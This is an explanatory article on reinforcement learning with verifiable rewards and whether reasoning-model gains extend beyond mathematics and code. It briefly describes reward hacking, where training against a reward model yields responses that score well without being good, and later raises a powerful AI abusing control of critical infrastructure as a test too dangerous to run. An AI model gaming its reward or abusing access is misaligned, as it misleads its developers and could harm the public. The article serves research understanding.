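# Whether reasoning-model gains are concentrated in tasks with automatic answer checking

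## How models are trained on answers that can be checked

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers make such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Such checks are easiest to build in mathematics and programming, and reasoning models have improved fastest there. The details of the training matter to two disputes among researchers: how far the gains reach beyond those subjects, and whether the training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

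### From base model to reward

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In a process called sampling, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. RLVR depends on the variation this randomness produces. Sixteen attempts at one hard question will usually differ, and a few may be right while the rest are wrong.

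The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins. The best-documented large example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its base model had 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and had learned to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained this model into DeepSeek-R1-Zero without human-written solutions to imitate. Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 responses to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models.

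Those figures imply more than five million graded responses. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner gives the need for so much grading as the main reason developers concentrate on mathematics and code. In her account, if people must grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay them to grade, whereas with automatic grading the main limit is computing power.

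The verifier decides whether an answer is correct. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open *Tulu 3* models (2024) with a verifier that extracted the last number in each response and compared it with the reference answer, the known correct answer. DeepSeek did much the same with 26,000 mathematics questions, asking for the final answer in a fixed format and giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It gave a separate reward, with the same weight, for laying out the response in the required format. The accuracy check ignores the working, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) sorted about 7,400 problems from a standard mathematics training set by the form of their answers. They found that 56% had answers from a limited range, which makes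 guessing easier. For almost a quarter of the set, the answer was a whole number between −10 and 10, so a random guess within that range would be right about one time in 21.

Programs are usually checked with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with what it should be. DeepSeek used 17,000 contest-style programming problems and 8,000 bugs from real software projects. Any program that behaves correctly passes, however it is written, but the model isn't penalized for faults that no test triggers.

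DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Formal proof languages remove that difficulty. In Lean, the best known of these, a proof is a piece of code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every detail of it, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains. Developers can use the result of that check as a reward. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), a language model writes whole Lean proofs, and the reward depends on whether they compile. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, AlphaProof. Google DeepMind (2024) had used AlphaProof as part of an entry that scored 28 out of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the level of a silver medal.

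Proof checking also works at a scale that no human referee could manage. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed it within a day. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two other tools confirmed that it proved the intended theorem, whose formal statement experts had already vetted. That vetting still needs people, because a kernel cannot check whether a formal statement captures what mathematicians mean by it. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the check establishes that the code proves the statement but does not explain the proof.

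### The objective, and one update by hand

In symbols, RLVR looks for the parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training collection, y is a response that the model with parameters θ samples for that prompt, and r(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. E is the expected value, the average over all prompts and all the responses the model might give. Because r(x, y) is always 0 or 1, its average, J(θ), is the probability that the verifier accepts one sampled answer to a randomly chosen prompt. This objective rewards clarity, tact and sound working only to the extent that they raise that probability. Many developers also subtract a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

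Nobody can compute this average exactly, so training estimates it from samples. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each response an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model samples eight responses and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The correct responses are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing each response's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.73 for each correct response and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

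The update then changes the parameters to make the tokens of the two correct responses more probable, with a weight of 1.73, and the tokens of the six wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.58. The total upward and downward weights balance, at about 3.46 each. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. In this basic form, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a false step in a correct response is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Only repetition over many samples can separate the two.

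With rewards of this kind, as Wang and colleagues show, the advantages depend only on how many responses in the group are right and how many are wrong. A correct response gets √(wrong/right) and a wrong one gets −√(right/wrong). For a group of eight:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
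| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

GRPO reinforces correct responses most strongly when they are rare. This helps when a rare success comes from good reasoning that the model seldom produces, but it does harm when the success comes from a guess. Wang and colleagues replaced this weighting with one that does not depend on the proportion of correct responses. In experiments on small open models, their version did about as well as GRPO on mathematics with open answers and better on questions with few possible answers.

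In the first row of the table, all eight responses are wrong, so the mean is 0 and every reward equals it. The standard deviation is also 0, which leaves the formula undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL term, if there is one. A group with eight correct responses is equally uninformative, but that is less of a concern.

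This happens often on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 contains no correct response about 85% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 16 times). Some developers discard such groups. The DAPO variant of GRPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead proposes a fixed score of +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, so that a group of failures at least pushes the model away from what it tried, though the group still has no correct answer to reinforce. The model can start solving a problem it never solves only indirectly, through what it learns on other problems or through a lucky change in what it samples. Much of the argument over whether RLVR adds abilities starts from this limit. Researchers test whether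 it does with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method, takes its score from a reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have a judge mark the better one in each pair. They then train the reward model to score each response so that the gap between two scores predicts which response the judge preferred. In the standard formula, which *Tulu 3* sets out, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

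Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compare two training objectives that differ only in the reward. One uses a verifier, which checks the final answer against a reference answer and so works only on prompts that come with one. The other uses a reward model, which scores the whole response without a reference answer, so it can grade a letter of condolence or a piece of career advice.

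Reward models are less reliable than automatic checkers. A reward model's score is a prediction of someone's preference, and long training against it tends to produce responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models in its reasoning training. It did use them on general requests when it built DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. (Its 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness came from another DeepSeek model acting as judge, a common substitute for costly human labels.) The Tulu 3 team tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's and got noisier results than with the verifier alone. Researchers have since tried methods that fall between reward models and automatic checkers, including model-based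 verifiers, which judge whether a free-form answer means the same as the reference, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

### How the method took shape

The parts of RLVR came together over about a year. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced GRPO, which needs less computation than PPO, an older algorithm that has to train a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a trained reward model, so GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate ideas. With GRPO, its 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

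Reasoning models drew wide attention when OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning, but did not disclose how it scored answers during training. Others' later results make it reasonable to infer that o1's gains came from automatic checking, but this is still an inference, as it is for most of the strongest commercial models released since.

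Two months later *Tulu 3* gave RLVR its name, while acknowledging earlier work that had trained on answer matching in mathematics alone. It used PPO, and the gains were modest. On GSM8K, its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards on a very large model and published the method. By that December, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called RLVR the new major stage in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

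### What makes a task checkable

Having a correct answer, being easy to check, and being checkable by a program are three separate properties of a question. People often conflate them by describing RLVR as suited to questions with a right answer.

Toner distinguishes between having a definite answer and being easy to check. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a given substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single correct version, yet anyone can quickly see whether it meets them. The Tulu 3 team trained on a simpler version of the poem task, using instructions with constraints that code can test, such as a required length or keyword. The code checks only those constraints, so the reward doesn't measure the quality of the writing.

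How quickly an answer can be checked is also separate from whether the check can be automated. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works properly, though building one takes a team of engineers years. Much of that check, however, relies on a person looking at the site. In software engineering, unit tests can grade a repair to a large program automatically, but DeepSeek found the tests so slow to run that it did little reinforcement learning on such work, and R1 improved little on it as a result.

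RLVR at scale needs tasks that a program can grade reliably and with few resources. An agreed correct answer helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Checkability also depends on how much work someone has done beforehand. Wei notes that a competition problem becomes trivial to grade once there is an answer key, and a programming problem once there are good tests. DeepSeek made 22,000 science questions gradable by using them in multiple-choice form. Lean does something similar for proofs, but they must be written as code. Some tasks have no known preparation of this kind. Wei's example is a new diet, which can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test.

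### Two questions about what comes next

Toner argues that the outlook for reasoning models depends on where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how much improvement in the graded areas carries over to other tasks. For rapid progress to continue, Toner argues, at least one of these questions must have a favorable answer for developers, and neither looked like a complete failure when the essay appeared. Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small share of what people want from AI, but that enough improvement would carry over for developers to cover much of the rest with small, hand-made sets of training tasks.

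The two questions are hard to separate from outside a company. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it trained the system with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. That could mean the company had found a way to grade such tasks at scale, or that a model already trained on mathematics and code needed only a little extra training. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with controlled experiments, but they mostly run them on small open models.

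Whether skill on automatically graded tasks carries over to other work matters to anyone who must oversee AI work they cannot easily check. This problem is growing because AI produces work faster than people can verify it, as Seb Murray writes for the MIT Sloan School of Management. If the skill carries over widely, a strong record on graded tasks is some reason to trust a model's legal analysis or research plan. Otherwise, that record is poor evidence about work for which reviewers have little other evidence.

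## The view that progress follows what can be checked

Some researchers hold that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easiest to check. They cite mathematics and programming as their main examples and expect similar progress wherever developers build a good automatic check. They expect slower progress elsewhere, because a model has to rely on skills that carry over from other training. Their evidence is mostly the record of commercial models and their own experience using them, with few controlled experiments.

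### Verifier's law

Wei calls the idea "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI to do something is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
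- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank several solutions to one problem, where a simpler check would only pass or fail them.

The list is based on the idea that neural networks learn most when they can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of information. Speed and scale allow more steps, while low noise and a continuous reward add information to each one. With a continuous reward, GRPO could learn even from a group of failures, because the scores would distinguish near misses from worse failures. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems also gives a continuous number. That average is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it does not help the model learn from a problem it never solves.

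Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a sophisticated form of guess-and-check. It can search, for example, for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better, so the problem has all five properties. AlphaEvolve also doesn't need to learn anything that applies to other problems. Machine-learning researchers normally test a system on problems it has not seen, but someone with a valuable unsolved problem may care only about that one. Successes of this kind therefore support verifier's law but don't show that skill carries over to other tasks.

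Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes somewhat beyond that forecast, since Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof and so gives no continuous reward.

The historical evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks and cannot show that AI improved less on them. The prediction about solvable tasks is also hard to refute, because anyone can call a task unsolvable when AI fails at it. The claim about ease of training is easier to test. It would count against the claim if models stayed poor at an easily checked task despite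 heavy training, or if they improved rapidly at a task that nobody could grade.

Andrej Karpathy reached much the same position in November 2025 by comparing AI with earlier computing. In *Verifiability*, he argues that the best way to predict whether AI will take over a job is now to ask whether the result can be verified. In the 1980s, he says, the best predictor was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Programmers wrote out that procedure by hand, whereas developers of neural networks choose an objective and training searches for a network that meets it.

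Karpathy thinks progress on a task depends on whether an AI can practice it. The environment must be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. In his view, an AI can acquire other skills only through generalization, which he treats as a matter of luck, or through weaker methods such as imitating people. Wei and Karpathy both expect AI to be far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder.

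Karpathy's list of verifiable things includes the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure viewing time exactly and train a system to increase it, but viewers may be no better off. So a task can be rewardable in Karpathy's sense but fail Wei's low-noise condition if the number doesn't measure what people want.

Checkability also doesn't determine what developers train on. In an April 2026 talk, summarized in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". In his account, models do very well on subjects that were part of their reinforcement learning and struggle on those outside their training data. He attributed the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, to the data OpenAI had chosen. This makes the law harder to test, because programming is both easy to check and very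 valuable to AI companies, so some of its lead may reflect how much they have spent on it.

### Checking while the model works

Checks can also help outside training. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported almost doubling his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. One of the main reasons was how well models were doing on very large software engineering (SWE) projects whose results are easy and cheap to verify.

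Greenblatt argues that checkability helps such projects in two ways. Developers can train models on tasks of this kind, and a model can check its own work as it goes. The model writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats the process until the budget runs out. A bad decision then wastes some time but seldom ruins the project. The tests may contain mistakes, so several models can write them separately, or one model can keep improving them.

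Greenblatt expresses the advantage in time horizons, a measure that the nonprofit evaluator METR uses. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long the people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about four, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. As of March 1, 2026, he put the best public models' horizon on such tasks between a month and several years.

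He also thought that horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Together, the two estimates imply that horizons on the most favorable software tasks were 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary work at those companies. All these figures are his own judgment, based on his trials and on results he had seen from others.

A simple calculation shows how self-checking could have such a large effect. Suppose each step of a project carries a 1% chance of a fatal mistake. The chance of completing n steps is then 0.99^n, which falls to one half at about 69 steps. If the model's tests catch and repair 95% of those mistakes, the risk per step falls to 0.05%, and the halfway point moves to about 1,386 steps, 20 times as far. Catching 97.5% would double that distance, and catching 98.75% would double it again. Each doubling takes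 a smaller improvement than the one before. Greenblatt similarly argues, without the numbers, that a model that could keep noticing and fixing its mistakes could complete tasks of any length, so horizons should grow at an accelerating rate as models approach that point.

The calculation is too simple because it assumes that every step is equally risky. If that were true, a model's 90% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 90% of the time, would be about a seventh of its 50% horizon. Greenblatt expected a far wider gap by the end of 2026, with 50% horizons of years to decades on these tasks and 90% horizons closer to hours or days. That would mean failures cluster in particular projects, presumably ones with an obstacle that more testing does not remove.

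### Three tiers of tasks

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three tiers:

| Tier | Can developers readily check it for training? | Can the model easily check it while working? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy and cheap to verify | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Checkable in training only | Yes | No |
| 3. Harder to check | No | No |

Forecasting could be an example of the second tier. A developer can train a model on questions about past events whose outcomes the model hasn't seen, and can score every answer. But a model asked about next year can't test its forecast before giving it.

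Greenblatt thinks performance differs much more between the first and second tiers than between the second and third. Developers can train on both of the first two tiers, so if training explained the whole advantage of checkable tasks, models should do about equally well on those two and clearly worse on the third. A larger gap between the first two suggests that much of the advantage comes from the model's ability to test and repair its own work. In that case, finding a way to grade a new kind of task in training would improve performance less than the record in programming suggests, unless the model could also run the check itself.

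Greenblatt's ranking of the gaps is an impression, and he gives no measurements for the second and third tiers. The tiers may also differ in other ways. For example, developers may have trained more on first-tier tasks because software tests take so few resources to run. An experiment could separate the effect of the tests from the effect of extra training by giving the same model the same tasks with and without access to the tests.

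A trial by Greenblatt gives more direct evidence that models do well in the first tier. He used software to coordinate models on two programming projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labor, and he judged that the models completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One result came close to beating a commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. Greenblatt did not disclose the projects, so others cannot repeat the trial.

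MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is a more public test. A model receives a command-line program, its documentation and a set of test cases, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. According to *Monday AI Radar 22*, Anthropic's Opus 4.0 succeeded on a task that required 650 lines of code, Opus 4.5 on one of 1,200 lines and Opus 4.6 on one of 7,700 lines. Epoch estimated that the last task would take a human programmer several weeks. These results show rapid progress on easily checked work, but MirrorCode has no comparable set of hard-to-check tasks.

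Models did much less well on some tasks even in the first tier. Greenblatt also asked them to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized heavily. The results were easy to check, yet the models made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt therefore treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension of difficulty. For example, a model may learn from a test that its program is still too slow without having an idea for making it faster.

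### Work that many hands can share

One commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned whether the models' horizons were really so long and proposed another measure. In it, an unlimited supply of people work on a project, each for T hours before leaving, and the horizon is the smallest T at which they could still finish it.

By that measure, rebuilding an existing program is a fairly short task. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write the missing piece and run all the tests to check that nothing else broke. The commenter thought that people with a few days each could finish a project this way, even if it would take one person months or years. Such a team would probably make many mistakes in behavior the tests did not cover, and write code that was hard to maintain. Models' attempts at this kind of work tend to have the same faults.

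The commenter attributed models' performance on the longest tasks more to how easily those tasks can be split up and delegated than to developers' ability to train on them. If that is right, models should look much less impressive on long tasks that can't be divided among a large team of newcomers, even if developers could grade those tasks perfectly.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and accepted that the horizon might be only a few days on the new measure. He said his estimates already assumed that the AI would cost no more than the people it would replace. He also thought that a week's horizon on the new measure would have larger practical effects than a week on the old one, because a company could have many copies of a model work on the pieces.

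Checking and splitting are hard to separate, because tests are a large part of what makes splitting possible. Without tests, a newcomer would have to understand the whole program before safely changing any of it. But some software is hard to build in small pieces even when people can test the finished product. Greenblatt mentions programs that rely heavily on algorithms and systems in which many processes run at once. Comparing models' results on such software with their results on equally testable programs that are easier to divide would show how much of the 20-fold gap depends on splitting.

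### Attempts that can be replayed

The commenter's objection concerns the model's work on a finished task. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, raised another difficulty, about training, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asks why models had improved so slowly at computer use, which means operating websites and applications as a person would. The outcome is easy to verify, for example by checking whether the right item was ordered, so on a simple reading of verifier's law, progress should have been fast.

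Patel answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. In programming, a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same software project with the same feature missing and compare what they do. But a thousand copies can't practice buying things on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, but Patel describes this as slow, labor-intensive work.

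A shared starting point matters because methods such as GRPO compare each attempt's score with the scores of the rest of its group. If the attempts were made under different conditions, a high score might only mean that the conditions were easier.

Karpathy's conditions already cover most of this, since an environment has to be resettable and efficient as well as rewardable. Wei's list covers less, because its conditions on speed and scale concern how quickly a developer can check solutions, not how easily a model can produce them. Patel's example is therefore an exception to Wei's version of the law but a fairly ordinary case under Karpathy's.

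Computer use is not a clean test, however. Patel acknowledges other reasons for slow progress, including a shortage of good training data that combines text with images. Video also uses a lot of a model's working memory, at around a million tokens an hour. Patel expects rapid progress once models can program well enough to build accurate copies of applications. If such copies became plentiful and computer use still lagged, a lack of simulators would be a poor explanation for the lag.

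Other domains look harder to simulate. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election thousands of times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. Patel traces the problem to models needing far more examples than people do to learn. A model that could learn from a handful of real campaigns would not need a simulator. AI companies are betting that practice on enough replayable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be replayed.

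### Several ways to be hard to check

Patel's election has a definite winner, and officials count the votes within days, but it is a poor training task because nobody can repeat it. Other tasks that people call hard to verify have quite different problems, and one can infer little from that label about how long any of these problems will last.

*Benchmarking real work* says that METR's tasks and others like them leave out much of this variety. It calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. A task may be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because people struggle to tell whether a clear goal has been achieved. The essay suggests that longer software projects contain more of both kinds of fuzzy work. If so, horizons measured on cleanly graded tasks overstate how much of a programmer's long-term work models can do.

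Some tasks are also hard to check because checking them is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, originally a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such tasks as "unsafe to verify". Researchers trying to make AI systems more capable can often test their work safely, but those trying to keep the systems under control may not be able to. A developer could find out whether a powerful system would abuse control of critical infrastructure by giving it that control, but the test could cause a disaster.

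In other cases the obstacle is the quality of the attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a trial in which 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, with one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. The trial scored each attempt against 14 requirements for a correct reproduction.

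Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so a pass-or-fail record would show a sudden leap, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the debate correctly, while o3's versions looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. According to the write-up, the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because the attempts were so bad that a check could hardly have distinguished between them. Once models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

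The trial covers a single task, and someone could list that task's requirements from a published paper. Nobody could write such a list for a research idea that no one has had yet. Still, the trial shows that a task can seem uncheckable for a reason that disappears as models improve.

The obstacles differ in what might remove them:

| What makes grading hard | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
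| The goal is unclear | Improving the design of a large program | Agreement on what counts as better |
| The goal is clear, but success is hard to recognize | Judging whether a research idea is promising | Better judges, human or AI |
| The check is expensive | Testing a change to a full-scale training run | More money, or smaller experiments that predict the result |
| The result takes years | Learning whether a new diet is healthy | Early signs that predict the outcome |
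| Nobody can repeat the attempt | Running an election campaign | Accurate simulations, or models that learn from fewer examples |
| The test is dangerous | Seeing whether a powerful AI abuses real control | A safe substitute for the real situation |
| All the attempts are too poor to rank | The debate experiment in 2023 | Better models |

Work that is hard to verify because checks are expensive is likely to become practical to check sooner than most other hard-to-verify work, because a company can pay for the checks if the task is valuable enough. When the goal is unclear, more computing power will not settle what people want. A single forecast for all hard-to-verify work is therefore likely to be wrong about much of it.

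### A delay or a lower ceiling

In June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic about AI's prospects on such work. He disputed Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which discusses the possibility of AI systems that fully build their own successors. He argued that less checkable skills follow a different curve from checkable ones and plateau at a lower level.

This is a stronger claim than verifier's law. If hard-to-check skills only improve more slowly, today's models' programming ability previews what later models will do in management or research strategy. If those skills stop improving at a lower level, waiting will not close the gap, and a forecaster who extends the trend in programming to all of AI research will expect too much. Wei's argument supports only the first possibility, since models may still improve at tasks that are harder to train on. Karpathy's argument leaves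 room for the second, because skills that depend on generalization could stall if little carries over from the tasks that developers can train on.

Greenblatt's account gives one reason why a gap might last. Even if training improved a model's skill at a hard-to-check task, the model would still lack an easy test to run while working. It would have to rely on its own judgment to find mistakes, so more of them would remain in the result. Greenblatt thinks models' judgment is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out long tasks. Since it is still improving, however, gains on hard-to-check tasks could just be delayed.

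To tell whether gains on open-ended tasks are delayed or have reached a limit, researchers would need to track partial progress on the same tasks over several generations of models. Pass-or-fail results could easily mislead them. In the debate trial, a researcher who recorded only complete successes would have seen almost no progress from GPT-3 to o3, and might have concluded that models had reached their limit shortly before they began to succeed.

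## The view that training on checkable tasks builds general ability

Other researchers expect that a model trained on enough checkable tasks will learn to solve problems in general, and will use that skill on work that no program can grade. In a June 2026 essay, Dwarkesh Patel describes this as the main research bet of the leading AI companies. The companies train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, simulated settings where a model can act and receive a score. They hope to produce an agent that can make progress on an open-ended task for weeks, despite mistakes and unclear instructions.

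The bet doesn't require models to learn as efficiently as people during training. Patel puts models at about a millionth of human efficiency, but supporters reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care more about how fast a model learns within a session from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Employers often say new staff need six months to become useful. If a model's context could hold six months of work, the model might learn a job without any change to its parameters.

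Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models particular software, such as Slack, if models will soon pick up such things as they go. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalize, and isn't trying to teach every skill this way. He compared this to earlier models trained only to predict text. By his account, OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to do things it had never seen in that exact form. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect performing a crude statistical regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement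 learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

The lack of automatic checks for many tasks weakens the analogy with GPT-2. OpenAI could extend GPT-2's training to most kinds of writing on the web because developers can train a model to predict any text, but they can't extend RLVR to every kind of task. Adding environments widens the range of checkable tasks a model trains on, but the developer still has to hope that the skill carries over to the rest.

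Amodei said that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others, but gave no measurements. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. If his prediction failed, he expected models to master the verifiable tasks but make only partial progress on the others.

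### OpenAI's Olympiad proofs

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that progress on such proofs required going "beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". He credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computing power while the model works. The online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement.

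In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, team member Alexander Wei said that progress on hard-to-verify tasks had been the early sign that the approach was working. The team avoided the formal language Lean because informal reasoning can be applied to more of the world's problems. Noam Brown said that OpenAI had used the techniques in other systems or planned to. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes their colleague Jerry Tworek as saying that the model received "very little IMO-specific work". Tworek also said that the same reinforcement learning system was behind OpenAI's general agent and the company's near-win in a programming contest.

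OpenAI published the proofs, which are good evidence that the model could write them. The evidence that the method is general is much weaker. The team withheld details of the method, including how it scored proofs during training, and did not publish results on other hard-to-verify tasks when it announced the medal.

Some participants in the online discussion also questioned whether proofs are hard to verify. One argued that a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by a program, so training might have exploited something specific to mathematics that wouldn't help an agent acting in the real world. Another replied that OpenAI meant only that proofs are much harder to grade than numerical answers, since they run to several pages and take experts a long time to check. OpenAI's earlier models had been much better at numerical problems than at proofs.

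On that more modest reading, the result mostly concerns Toner's first question, about where developers can grade answers. If OpenAI rewarded the model for good proofs, it had found a way to grade a new kind of task, and the medal is little evidence about tasks OpenAI could not grade. The proofs' style also suggests a limit on how far skills spread, since the model learned to write correct proofs without learning to write them clearly. Alexander Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and said that the team knew how to make the proofs more readable but had not worked hard on it.

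### Anthropic's evidence on open-ended work

In its June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic states that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Ord disputed this claim.

One of the essay's measures is how often Claude succeeded at the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's own programmers gave it. The rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged each session, counting it as a success if the model had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move the figures in the short term.

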